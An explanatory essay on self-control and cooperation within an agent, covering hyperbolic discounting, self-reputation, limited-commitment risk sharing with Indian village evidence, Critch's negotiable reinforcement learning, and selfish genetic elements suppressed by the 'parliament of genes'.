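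Suppose a person can choose between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that comes one unit of time later. When the smaller reward is five units away, it is worth 1 to her and the larger one is worth about 1.43, so she plans to wait. When she can have the smaller reward at once, it is worth 6 and the larger one is worth 5, so she takes the smaller. Her preference changes half a unit before the smaller reward is due.

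*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews evidence that hyperbolic curves fit the choices of people and animals better than exponential ones. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (Ainslie and Monterosso) describes a 1995 experiment in which more than 90% of participants switched from a smaller cash reward to a larger, later one when the delays to both rewards got longer. Some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to stop a tempting option from appearing later.

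### Adding up a series of choices

Suppose the person faces the same choice every five units of time and has to choose now for the whole series. The table shows what each policy is worth to her at the moment the first 6 is available.

| Number of choices taken together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 6 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 7.55 | 7.92 | 8.21 |
| Always wait for the 10 | 5.00 | 6.43 | 7.26 | 7.85 | 8.30 |

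She prefers to wait once she considers five choices together. Waiting loses her 1 today, but she already prefers to wait in all the later choices, and waiting in the next four gains her about 1.1 in total. Ainslie calls this effect bundling.

Exponential discounting produces no such reversal. If δ is 0.5, waiting for the first 10 is again worth 5. But the next 6 is now worth 0.19 and the next 10 only 0.16. The smaller reward is worth more by the same proportion in every pair, so the smaller rewards are worth more in total however many pairs she adds up.

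Many economists use a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which discounts exponentially by a factor δ per period and then multiplies every future payoff by an extra factor, β, to represent the pull of the present. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, she prefers to wait once she considers two choices together, but with δ at 0.7 she never does, however many choices she combines. Ainslie objects that this version explains self-control only in people who are already patient about everything except the immediate present.

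### Today's choice as a test case

Bundling alone doesn't explain willpower, because a tempted person usually chooses one reward at a time. She would most like to take the 6 today and wait on every later occasion. Over five choices, that plan is worth 9.3 to her, compared with 8.3 for waiting every time. But when the next occasion comes, she will want to make the same exception.

According to Ainslie, a person facing temptation treats each choice as a test case. If she gives in today, she expects to give in next time too, so the whole series seems to depend on what she does now. This puts her successive selves in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that a later self gives in because it no longer expects the plan to survive and holding out seems pointless, not because it wants to retaliate. The prospect of that collapse deters the self that is tempted now, much as a threat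 would.

Suppose that holding out today raises the probability that she holds out on all later occasions. To be worth the effort, it has to raise that probability by about 91 percentage points if there are five choices in the series, 61 if there are ten, and 46 if there are twenty. A rule is therefore easier to keep if she sees many later choices as depending on it.

Ainslie and Monterosso illustrate this with a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will certainly smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, she has no reason to refuse a cigarette today. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, one last cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future smoking is still in doubt, which suggests she values refusal as a precedent.

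Such a rule is vulnerable to excuses. An alcoholic may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then notice that the same excuse works for her birthday. Ainslie thinks the clear line between some drinking and none protects against this, whereas a dieter has to eat something and can always redraw the line. He cites older studies in which about half of alcoholics quit but only 5% of overweight dieters kept their weight down. Alcoholism and obesity differ in many other ways, so these figures are weak evidence for his explanation.

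### What students and rats chose

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling with students in 2001. According to Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), auctions first identified two sums of money for each student. The student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days.

The students then faced the immediate choice again, this time knowing that they would face it again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. When they remained free to choose differently each time, 33% switched to the larger sum. When the experimenters also suggested that today's choice was the best indication of later ones, 46% switched, though with so few students the difference from 33% was not statistically significant. When the students had to make all five choices at once, 84% switched. The pattern was the same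 when the experiment used slices of pizza.

The 84% is good evidence against exponential discounting, but it doesn't show whether hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the better description, because both can produce bundling. It also isn't evidence of willpower, because these students had no later opportunity to give in. The other two figures are more directly relevant to test cases. However, the experimenters had chosen sums close to the point where each student's preference changed, so some of the 33% may simply have wavered.

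Ainslie and Monterosso also ran a bundling experiment with eight rats, which chose between a little sugar water at once and more three seconds later. All eight tolerated the delay better when one choice settled the next three trials. People tend to discount large totals less steeply than small ones, which might explain the students' patience without any bundling. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, notes that researchers have found this tendency only in humans, so it is unlikely to explain the rats' behaviour. He concedes that the test-case idea is poorly suited to experiment, and he relies on thought experiments like the one with the angel.

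### If today's choice is only a symptom

Critics can object that a lapse today may be evidence of a lapse tomorrow without causing it. Suppose a person has either a strong or a weak will, and this determines whether she drinks on both days. Drinking today is then a sign that she will drink tomorrow, but refusing today doesn't strengthen her will. Tomorrow's self also can't punish today's self, which will already have had its drink.

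People sometimes act to get good news. In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, participants held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the pain was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand in longer, although doing so could not have improved their hearts. The experiment does not show that people have good reason to behave this way.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people forget how strong a past temptation felt but remember what they did, so they judge their willpower by their own behaviour. Today's choice then affects tomorrow's by influencing what tomorrow's self believes about its willpower.

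Suppose a student plans to work on both days of a weekend. Each morning she can take the day off, which gives her a benefit of 2 immediately, or start work. If she starts, she decides in the afternoon whether to continue. Stopping leaves her with 5. Continuing causes discomfort of 4 and gives her 11 later. When she is tempted to stop, the discomfort feels like 5 if her will is strong and 8 if it is weak, and she can tell which it is only at that moment. Before counting discomfort, continuing gives her 6 more than stopping. So on Sunday, when she has no later day to consider, she continues if her will is strong and stops if it is weak.

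On Sunday morning, taking the day off is so tempting that its payoff of 2 feels like 6. She expects 7 from starting work if her will is strong and 5 if it is weak. She therefore starts only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that her will is strong.

Now suppose she has a weak will and is tempted to stop on Saturday afternoon. Continuing feels 2 worse than stopping. But if she stops, she will conclude on Sunday that her will is weak and won't start. She would then get 2 on Sunday instead of 5, a loss worth 2.7 on Saturday if δ is 0.9. That is more than the 2 she would gain by stopping, so she continues.

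This is the same kind of reputation that a lasting part can build with short-lived drives, except that the person builds it with herself. It depends on imperfect memory. If she could recall exactly how Saturday's temptation felt, she would learn nothing new from her behaviour and would have no reputation to protect by continuing. But she also has to remember her lapses. With only an even chance of remembering one, the expected loss falls to 1.35 and she stops.

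A diary can help, although a person who has lapsed has an incentive not to record the lapse. Bénabou and Tirole show that a diary can work even if she records only her successes, because she will later read a blank page as a lapse. This works only if faking a convincing entry takes more effort than it is worth.

### When control weakens trust, or rules become too strict

Suppose the student begins the weekend thinking there is only a 40% chance that her will is strong. If she always continued on Saturday even with a weak will, she would learn nothing from succeeding, and on Sunday she wouldn't start. In equilibrium, she continues with probability 2/3 if her will is weak. A Saturday without a lapse raises her confidence to 50%, which is just enough to make her willing to try again. Overall, there is about a 59% chance that she starts work on Sunday.

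If her parents force her to finish Saturday's work, she learns nothing about her will. Her confidence stays at 40%, and on Sunday, without her parents there, she doesn't start. Bénabou and Tirole find that such control makes no difference to people confident enough to try anyway, and benefits those who would otherwise never try. It harms people in between, who could have built up trust in themselves. They cite psychologists who observed that children under strong parental pressure use fewer controls of their own as adults, but impulsive children may also attract more pressure in the first place.

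Self-reputation can also make people too strict with themselves. Suppose the student is ill one day in five, and continuing on those days costs her 7 but gains only 6. Even with a strong will, she feels this cost as 8.75, so if she is ill on Saturday, continuing feels 2.75 worse than stopping. But if stopping would convince her on Sunday that her will was weak, she would lose about 4.1 on average. Because that loss is larger, she keeps working while ill to prove to herself that her will is strong.

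Bénabou and Tirole use this result to explain compulsive behaviour such as workaholism and anorexia. Their model shows that fear of appearing weak to oneself could produce such behaviour, but not that it does so in actual patients. A person with enough confidence can also settle into a more forgiving rule that accepts illness as an excuse, if she can later tell real illness from invented illness. When people can't tell the difference, the weak-willed make more false excuses, and the strong-willed become more compulsive because they no longer trust even genuine excuses.

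Some people seem to expect that they will be too strict with themselves. In experiments by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, about a quarter of participants chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal as a possible prize over cash of equal or greater value. They explained that they would have spent the cash on something sensible, like the rent.

### Saving when there is little to lose

A personal rule could also work for someone who already knows how strong her willpower is, if her later selves respond to a breach by behaving worse. *Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) applies this idea to saving. In the model, a person with quasi-hyperbolic preferences decides in each period how much to spend and save, and she can borrow only up to a limit. A personal rule is any path of saving that her successive selves can sustain as a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

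In this model, the worst punishment for a breach is one period of heavy spending, after which the person returns to the plan that is best for her in the long run. This hurts the self that broke the rule because it wanted its successors to save. If she has few assets, however, the threat is weak because the borrowing limit leaves her little to squander.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that people with intermediate patience face two thresholds of wealth. Above the higher one, some personal rule lets a person keep accumulating assets, while below the lower one, no rule can stop her from running down her savings. In the earlier working paper of the same title, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2013) warn that the proof is harder than this intuition suggests, because the worst punishment sometimes becomes milder as wealth increases. But the overall pattern still holds, so poverty can undermine the self-control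 a person needs to escape it.

Locking money away may therefore help poor savers and hinder richer ones. An account that allows no withdrawals limits the harm a lapse can do, which weakens any rule the person could already keep, much as a better formal contract can weaken an informal deal. Bernheim and colleagues suggest an account that locks the money until the saver reaches a target and then releases all of it.

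Bénabou and Tirole chose not to model personal rules as threats of this kind, because such games have many equilibria and successive selves might agree to cancel a punishment once it is due. In their model, a lapse changes what the person believes about herself, and she can't undo that by deciding to start afresh.

### Selves that expect the worst of one another

Bad expectations about later selves might likewise sustain a bad rule. The online essay *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, written under Ngo's mentorship, describes a man who wants to be hard-working but keeps staying up late to work. He would work better the next day if he went to bed early, but he doesn't trust tomorrow's self to use the day well.

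The essay models an agent as a series of momentary selves. Each self chooses an action in response to what has happened so far and has beliefs about what its successors will do. They all share one exponentially discounted total reward, so they have no conflict of interest. The agent is locally rational if each self does the best it can, given its beliefs and the history that actually occurs. In the formal example, a locally rational agent sticks to a poor routine because each self believes that its successors would punish any departure forever.

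Successive selves can predict one another correctly and still get only half of what they could have had. For example, suppose the agent can choose an option worth 0, 1 or 2 every day, and each self chooses 1 if all its predecessors did and 0 otherwise. A self that took the 2 would expect nothing on any later day, so if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, it does at least as well by choosing 1.

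The essay itself doubts that later selves would carry out such a threat. In the simple case they would not, because once some self has taken the 2, the next one also does better by taking 2 than by taking 0. We can also show that no credible threat would work here. Let *v* be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A self can always take 2 today, and its successors will then get at least *v*, so

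*v* ≥ 2(1 − δ) + δ*v*,

which means that *v* is at least 2. If all the selves share one exponentially discounted goal, as in the essay, they can get stuck only through threats that they would not carry out. Selves that discount hyperbolically have partly different goals, so this proof doesn't apply to them.

The essay replies that subgame perfection may be too strict a test, because people do punish others even when doing so hurts themselves. An agent whose identity involved distrusting its future selves might do the same. More generally, it conjectures that many stable patterns of behavior rest on a shared identity, which successive selves respect without working out what the others will do. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because sobriety has become part of who she is, rather than because she has calculated how drinking would affect her later choices.

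The essay doesn't prove this conjecture or state it precisely. A shared identity could explain how selves settle on one rule among many, but like Ngo's focal point, it doesn't explain why a tempted self would follow the rule. One possible reason, based on Bénabou and Tirole's model, is that acting out of character would damage a belief the person needs later.

The essay also describes a 2025 model by de Font-Reaulx in which a "night" self keeps a "day" self's commitments to build a reputation for later rounds. Each round represents a different day, but the essay points out that the same two selves return every time. They are therefore more like lasting partners than successive selves.

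### Reasoning as one person over time

Some philosophers explain willpower without a bargain. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, imagines someone deciding whether to have a biscuit with her coffee. Before she starts, she prefers one biscuit to none and none to two, but she knows that after the first she will want a second. If each self acts only on its own preferences, the first self foresees the second biscuit and eats none, although every self would rather have had one than none.

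Gold's solution is team reasoning, in which a member of a group asks "What should we do?" and then does its part. The self tempted by the second biscuit can ask what would be best for the person over time, and stop at one if that is the answer. It doesn't need to fear a later self or protect a reputation. *Cooperating with yourself* (Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, 2024) studies related forms of cooperation in a model of saving, where successive selves follow the Golden Rule or Kant's categorical imperative.

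Team reasoning explains what a self will do if it identifies with the whole person, but not why the self should identify that way. Gold accepts that both resisting temptation and giving in can be rational, depending on whether the self reasons for the moment or for the person over time. She thinks an argument for resisting has to go beyond what best serves a given set of goals.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, argues instead that resisting temptation can be rational by the person's own values and policies. In his example, someone has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner but is tempted by a second. The policy organises her life over time, so it may represent what she stands for better than a passing preference does. She also knows she would regret the second glass, and someone who makes plans normally cares how she will see things later.

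These explanations and the bargaining account predict different behavior when a temptation will never return and the person will soon forget it. If willpower depends on precedent or self-reputation, she has no reason to resist. If she reasons as one person over time or expects to regret the result, she may still resist, as long as giving in would leave her worse off later.

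## How do parts share gains and losses when any of them can quit?

The parts of a person often have uneven luck. A deadline can give the work motive nearly all of the day's usable hours, and a cancelled meeting can give the rest motive a free afternoon. If an extra hour is worth less to a part the more hours it already has, both parts gain in the long run when the lucky one gives some of its time to the other. The parts then insure each other without an outside insurer, so the part that is well off today must prefer giving now and being helped later to keeping everything and standing alone. Economists say there is limited commitment when any party may leave whenever leaving is worth more than staying.

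Suppose two parts have 2 units of usable time between them each day. A fair coin decides which part gets 1.5 and which gets 0.5, and neither can save time for later. A part's payoff is the natural logarithm of the time it ends up with, so going from 0.5 to 1 raises its payoff by 0.69, while going from 1.5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.41. If they never share, each part's average daily payoff is −0.144. If they always split the time equally, it is 0.

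The lucky part gains 0.41 today by refusing to share, and loses 0.144 a day from tomorrow. It shares equally only if

0.405 ≤ 0.144 × δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least about 0.74.

Less patient parts may still share something. If the lucky part gives up a tiny amount *x*, it loses *x*/1.5 today. On each later day it is equally likely to lose *x*/1.5 again or to gain *x*/0.5, an average gain of 2*x*/3. Today's loss is also 2*x*/3, so the transfer is worthwhile only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 0.5. Larger transfers bring a smaller future gain relative to today's loss, so no sharing is possible if δ is below 0.5.

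Between these thresholds, the parts share as much as the lucky one will accept. With δ at 0.6, the least it will accept is the amount *c* that satisfies

ln *c* + 0.75[ln *c* + ln(2 − *c*)] = ln 1.5 + 0.75[ln 1.5 + ln 0.5].

The solution is about 1.29, so the lucky part gives away about 0.21. The table shows the result for other values of δ.

| δ | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.74 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
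| Time the lucky part keeps | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Sharing is easier to sustain when luck is more uneven, because a part that quits is then worse off on its own. If the coin divided the time 1.8 to 0.2, equal sharing would need a δ of only about 0.54. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) shows that a stronger dislike of risk also makes full sharing easier to sustain.

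### Moving the weights as little as possible

A joint decision can favour one part over another. A part's Pareto weight is how much its interests count in that decision. With logarithmic payoffs, each part's share of the time is proportional to its weight, so a split of 1.29 to 0.71 corresponds to weights of about 65% and 35%.

The rule for changing these weights comes from a wage model in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988). In the model, a worker who dislikes risk and a firm that is indifferent to it can each walk away at any time and trade at the market wage, which varies at random. In the best self-enforcing contract, each market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages around it. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the current range, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in. Contract wages therefore change less than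 market wages.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) prove a similar rule in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* for two households that may both dislike risk. The households' relative Pareto weights stay fixed until one household would rather leave, then shift just enough to make it stay.

*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007), a survey, explains why the best contract changes the wage only when the firm or the worker would otherwise leave. Suppose the worker's wage is due to fall tomorrow although the firm would not be tempted to leave. The firm could pay slightly less today and slightly more tomorrow. Because the worker prefers steadier pay, the firm can profit from this change without making the worker worse off. The higher wage tomorrow also gives the worker more reason to stay. The original contract was therefore not the best available.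 By the same argument, the wage should rise only when the worker would otherwise leave.

### How one lucky day can matter for years

Under this rule, temporary luck can have permanent effects. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the rest motive starts with a weight of 30%. On an unlucky day it gets 0.6 units of time, which is better than the 0.5 it would have alone. But on its first lucky day, it could keep 1.5 by leaving. To prevent this, the parts must raise its share to about 0.97. The rest motive then keeps that share on every later day, lucky or not, because neither part would then gain by leaving.

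Kocherlakota proves that if the parts are patient enough for some constant split, equal or unequal, to last forever, they eventually settle on one such split, whatever weights they started with. If no constant split can last, the weights keep moving, and in the long run the chance of each possible division no longer depends on the starting weights. Kocherlakota (1996) therefore concludes in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that imperfect sharing can be the best arrangement available to impatient people, even when everyone knows what everyone else has.

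A lucky day can also affect how the parts share on later days. Suppose a third of days are even, with each part getting 1 unit, and the remaining days are equally likely to favour either part. With δ at 0.75, the lucky part keeps about 1.10 units. If the next day is even, that part still gets 1.10 and the other gets 0.90. They keep these shares until the other part has a lucky day, when they swap. Without this later benefit, the lucky part would want to keep more on the lucky day.

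Ligon and colleagues point out that this looks like a loan, because the unlucky household receives help and then makes steady repayments. But if it suffers another loss, it gets the same help as before and the repayments start again, however much it still owed. If the other household has a loss first, the roles reverse and the old debt disappears. With three possible income levels, a household may have to give resources to the other even when it has less, because its repayments are larger than the help it would otherwise get.

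These results assume that both parts can leave. If only the work motive can leave in the original coin-toss example, its share can rise but never needs to fall. With δ at 0.6, its first lucky day raises its share to about 1.08 for good. The rest motive then gets 0.92 every day, which is still better for it than standing alone. The parts can therefore keep a steady split at a level of patience where they would not if both could leave.

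### Carrying earlier promises forward

The usual way to plan over time is to solve a Bellman equation, which identifies the best choice in each current situation. With limited commitment, the best choice also depends on the past. Even when two parts have the same resources and prospects, the right split depends on which of them was lucky most recently.

Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, solve this problem by adding a variable that summarises earlier commitments. Here, the variable is the two parts' pair of Pareto weights. Each day's decision then depends only on that day's resources and the weights carried over from the day before.

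Suppose δ is 0.6 and both weights start at 1. If the work motive is lucky first, it must get 1.83 times as much time as the rest motive, so the parts raise its weight to 1.83. If the rest motive is lucky next, it must get 1.83 times as much time as the work motive, so its weight rises from 1 to about 3.35. Under this method, a part's weight never falls, so a part loses influence only when another part's weight grows.

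This method works only if the weights determine how the parts divide their resources. If an extra hour were always worth the same to both parts, equal weights would fit every split, so they could not be used to record what each part had been promised. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, extend the method to such cases by adding the result of a lottery to the information carried forward. Marimon and Werner (2021) extend it to problems where the slope of the plan's value curve changes abruptly at some points.

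### Making it harder or easier to leave

Ligon and colleagues allow for direct penalties as well as the loss of future help. For instance, villagers who refuse to help a neighbour may face social disapproval. In the coin-toss example with δ at 0.6, a single penalty of 0.19 would be enough for full sharing. That is about as bad for a part as losing 17% of one day's time.

Outside help can have the opposite effect. Suppose an outsider guarantees the unlucky part 0.6 instead of 0.5 by taking 0.1 from the lucky one. With δ at 0.6, the parts then have no reason to share anything further. The lucky part ends up with 1.4, compared with 1.29 under their own deal alone, and both parts are worse off on average. Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull found that compulsory public insurance can similarly weaken private insurance by improving the fallback, so its overall effect may be good or bad.

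The ability to save can also make a deal either harder or easier to sustain. A household with savings has less to fear from quitting, but it may be able to deposit some of those savings with others as a bond that it loses if it breaks the deal.

Ligon and colleagues note that when one party refuses to share, the parties can punish it and still keep sharing, by moving to the best arrangement that gives the offender no more than it would get by leaving. The victim then gets the largest share it can have, so this punishment, unlike grim trigger, is renegotiation-proof.

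With more than two parts, some could leave together and keep sharing among themselves. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold criticises the standard model for assuming that a whole group can coordinate on a deal but a subgroup that leaves cannot. If several of a person's motives can still support one another after abandoning a wider plan, the threat of exclusion deters them less than the two-part model suggests.

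### Winning influence through better predictions

Weights can also move when nobody can leave. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties with different aims and beliefs who build a machine to act for both. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off, by that party's own beliefs, without making the other worse off.

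Such a policy has to evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs. It also has to shift priority towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to it.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

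Suppose Alice's and Bob's weights start equal. If the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then has a weighted value of 27, while splitting it has a weighted value of 20. With fixed equal weights, the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. Fixed weights are the right solution only when the parties have the same beliefs, as in an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

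Many small differences in prediction can add up. If two parties start with equal weights, and one gives probability 0.6 to each of ten observations while the other gives 0.4, their weights become about 98% and 2%.

Critch's parties choose the policy before the machine observes anything, and the machine carries it out even if the loser no longer approves. Bob, for example, would want to withdraw once he saw a red cake, but he could not. It is reasonable to assume the parties are bound if they cannot change the machine afterwards, but the parts of an agent may have nothing that binds them this way.

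Suppose the two parts in the coin-toss example, with δ at 0.8, share equally and then bet on a fact that affects neither's resources. They hold the same 90% and 10% beliefs as Alice and Bob. Under a binding deal, the loser's share would fall permanently from 1 to 0.2. If the loser can leave, it will not accept less than 0.5 even on an unlucky day, and its first lucky day will raise its share back to 0.97. Parts that can leave can therefore make only much smaller bets.

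The table separates the two reasons for a change in power.

| | Threats to leave | Bets on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What changes the weights | A part would do better alone | One part predicted events better |
| Possible if all parts have the same beliefs | Yes | No |
| Possible if no part can leave | No | Yes |

A single event can involve both. Suppose the rest motive predicts that a third late night will exhaust the person, while the work motive predicts that she will be fine. If she is exhausted, the rest motive predicted better, but it may also have gained control of the day because she can no longer work. An observer who sees only that she starts going to bed earlier cannot tell whether the rest motive gained influence from its better prediction or from her inability to work.

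### What happened in three Indian villages

Farming households face risks much like those in these models, because a bad harvest may hit one family and spare its neighbour. Ligon and colleagues used six years of survey data on about 35 households in each of three villages in southern India. Robert Townsend had earlier found that households shared much of their risk, but that a family's consumption still depended partly on its own income.

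The researchers compared four models. In the first, households don't share at all, and in the second, they share fully. In the other two, they share under limited commitment, with weights that either return to their original values after a temptation passes or keep their new values. The table gives the correlation between each model's predicted consumption and households' actual consumption.

| | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
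|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full sharing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Limited commitment, weights return | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Limited commitment, weights last | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Limited commitment fits better than either extreme in all three villages. The evidence that changes in the weights persist is much weaker, because the last two rows differ by at most 0.03.

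The model with lasting weights also explains much of how consumption responds to income. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed about 12% as much in Shirapur and 13% as much in Kanzara. The model, fitted to changes in consumption shares, predicted about 12.5% and 13%. The match was much worse in Aurepalle, where the model predicted 12.5% and the actual response was 28%, though Ligon and colleagues describe the predictions as in line with the data.

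This version of the model predicted more inequality than the villages had, and richer households consumed less than it predicted. When the researchers fitted the model to levels of consumption instead, it matched inequality better but predicted that consumption would hardly respond to changes in income. They also had to leave out saving to make the calculations manageable. That may be a serious omission, since recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption.

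### What happens inside a household

Ligon and colleagues suggest that treating each household as a single decision-maker may also have been a mistake. Maurizio Mazzocco tested this kind of assumption in 2007 with data on spending by American households. If spouses could commit fully, later changes in either spouse's prospects would not alter the relative weights set at the start of the marriage. He strongly rejected the hypothesis of full commitment.

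Changes in divorce law give more direct evidence that threats to leave move the weights than a rejection of full commitment does, because they alter what happens when a spouse leaves. In 2015, Alessandra Voena studied American states that began to allow one spouse to divorce without the other's consent. Where the law also required couples to divide their property equally, the change was associated with higher household saving and lower employment among wives. Her model explains this as a shift in favour of wives who had been receiving less than half of the household's resources, which the possibility of divorce could cause even in couples who stayed married.

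### What could a motive keep if it left?

No study here measured risk sharing between the parts of one person, so applying the theory to them requires some assumptions. The shared resource must be something one part can give up and another can use, such as an hour, a night's sleep or a period of concentration. A part is well off when circumstances give it control over more of that resource than usual. Each part must also value an extra unit less the more it already has. A motive that valued every hour equally would gain nothing from insurance that steadied its share.

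A part that quit would keep whatever control each day gave it, without helping the others or getting their help. The work motive might take full control near deadlines, then lose it to the rest motive on the evenings afterward. A part that needed the others' cooperation to keep control would gain nothing by quitting, so temporary luck would not increase its weight.

The theory explains how the weights change but not what sets them at the start. The starting weights could come from habit, temperament or earlier bargaining. Whether a person with changing weights still acts on a single utility function is a separate question.

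The theory makes a prediction that could distinguish bargaining from habit. Suppose a month of deadlines leaves the work motive with more influence. If the extra influence is a habit, it might fade gradually over ordinary weeks. If it results from a bargain like the one in these models, it should last through those weeks and then end abruptly when the rest motive has enough control to do better alone, perhaps during an illness or a holiday.

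## Do genes and cells cooperate by reciprocity or by shared fate?

In the deals described so far, a part cooperates because the others would treat it worse if it didn't. The genes and cells of an animal cooperate more closely than most people's motives do, but few of them respond to how the others have behaved. Their cooperation may therefore depend on something other than a deal.

Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that unrelated animals could evolve to help one another if they met repeatedly and stopped helping those that gave nothing back. Ten years later, Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton modelled this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They showed that tit-for-tat, once common, can resist defectors if partners are likely enough to meet again. Reciprocity in this sense is help that depends on the partner's past conduct.

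Relatedness, shared fate and policing can also produce cooperation. The table separates the four causes by what would happen to a part that cheated.

| Cause | What happens to a part that cheats |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Its partners give it less in later dealings |
| Relatedness | Its victims carry copies of its genes, so those genes lose what the victims lose |
| Shared fate | The whole reproduces less, and the part cannot reproduce without it |
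| Policing | Other parts cancel its gain or destroy it, even if they will never deal with it again |

Relatedness can have the same effect as patience. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers grab in the shared day, while everyone else keeps to the plan. If a carrier's partner has the same gene with probability *r*, the carrier gets 1 with probability *r* and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4*r*. This is less than 3 if *r* is above 1/2. A part that cheats under grim trigger averages 5 − 4δ a day, so the threshold is the same. The gene fails because its carriers meet each other too often, and nobody has to retaliate.

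Under shared fate, the parts can gain only through what they produce together. If they always split the day's total payoff equally, grabbing lowers a part's own payoff whatever the other does, as it did when each part valued the other's payoff as much as its own. So the parts cooperate even if they meet only once.

### A fair lottery among genes

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of entering any given egg or sperm. Genes from different parts of the genome also have to leave the body in the same eggs and sperm. A gene that cannot improve its odds of getting into them can spread only by helping the body have more offspring, much as a part that always gets an equal share of the total can gain only by increasing the total.

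Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this harms the organism or doesn't help it (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). One example is *Segregation Distorter*, a group of genes in fruit flies that kills sperm carrying a particular sequence on the rival chromosome (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025, *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*). The male becomes less fertile, but a larger share of his surviving sperm carry the distorter.

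In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that a "parliament of genes" keeps selfish genes in check. A gene that spreads at the body's expense also harms most of the other genes in that body. Those genes are far more numerous, so a mutation that suppresses the selfish gene is likely to arise among them and spread.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models genes that increase their own transmission by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. Suppose a parent with one copy of a distorter passes it to 80% of its offspring, instead of the usual 50%, but has 30% fewer offspring. For every offspring the parent would otherwise have had, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 offspring inherit the distorter, instead of 0.5. The distorter therefore spreads through the population, although its carriers have fewer offspring.

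Suppose a gene elsewhere in the genome can silence the distorter, but doing so reduces the body's offspring by 10%. Where the distorter is universal, bodies with this suppressor have 0.9 offspring for every 0.7 that the others have, so the suppressor spreads. The distorter then has no advantage in the lottery, but its carriers still have fewer offspring because of the silencing, so it disappears. In the model, a suppressor spreads exactly when suppression reduces the body's offspring by less than distortion does.

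A weak distorter can survive because it does less harm than silencing it would. But Scott and West find that selection favours stronger distorters as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm to the body. In one of their numerical examples, a distorter escapes suppression only if it enters no more than 60% of offspring, while selection pushes it towards entering all of them. Distorters therefore tend to become strong enough for suppressors to spread.

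Leigh called the genes that gain from a distortion a cabal and the rest the commonwealth. If the cabal makes up a share θ of the genome, and distorters and suppressors are equally likely to arise at each location, the average distortion over evolutionary time is about

*k* × θ/(1 − θ),

where *k* is the strength of an unsuppressed distorter. Scott and West estimate that the genes that would benefit from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome in human females. For a distorter of strength 0.6, the average distortion would then be only 0.025. In the earlier models of community enforcement, large groups were harder to police. Here a larger majority is an advantage, because a suppressor from any one of its members can be enough.

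Sex ratios provide some of the best evidence that other genes suppress selfish ones. Certain genes on the X chromosome kill sperm that carry a Y, so their carriers father mostly daughters. Scott and West report that researchers have found suppressors in most species with such genes. Crosses between fruit fly species can also produce skewed sex ratios that neither species normally has, presumably because the cross separates these genes from the suppressors that had hidden their effects.

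Scott and West leave *Segregation Distorter* out of their model because it spreads by disabling rival sperm rather than by distorting a trait. But Chang and colleagues found that suppressors of it were widespread among 90 fruit fly strains, so the rest of the genome can resist this kind of cheating too. The resistance doesn't always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

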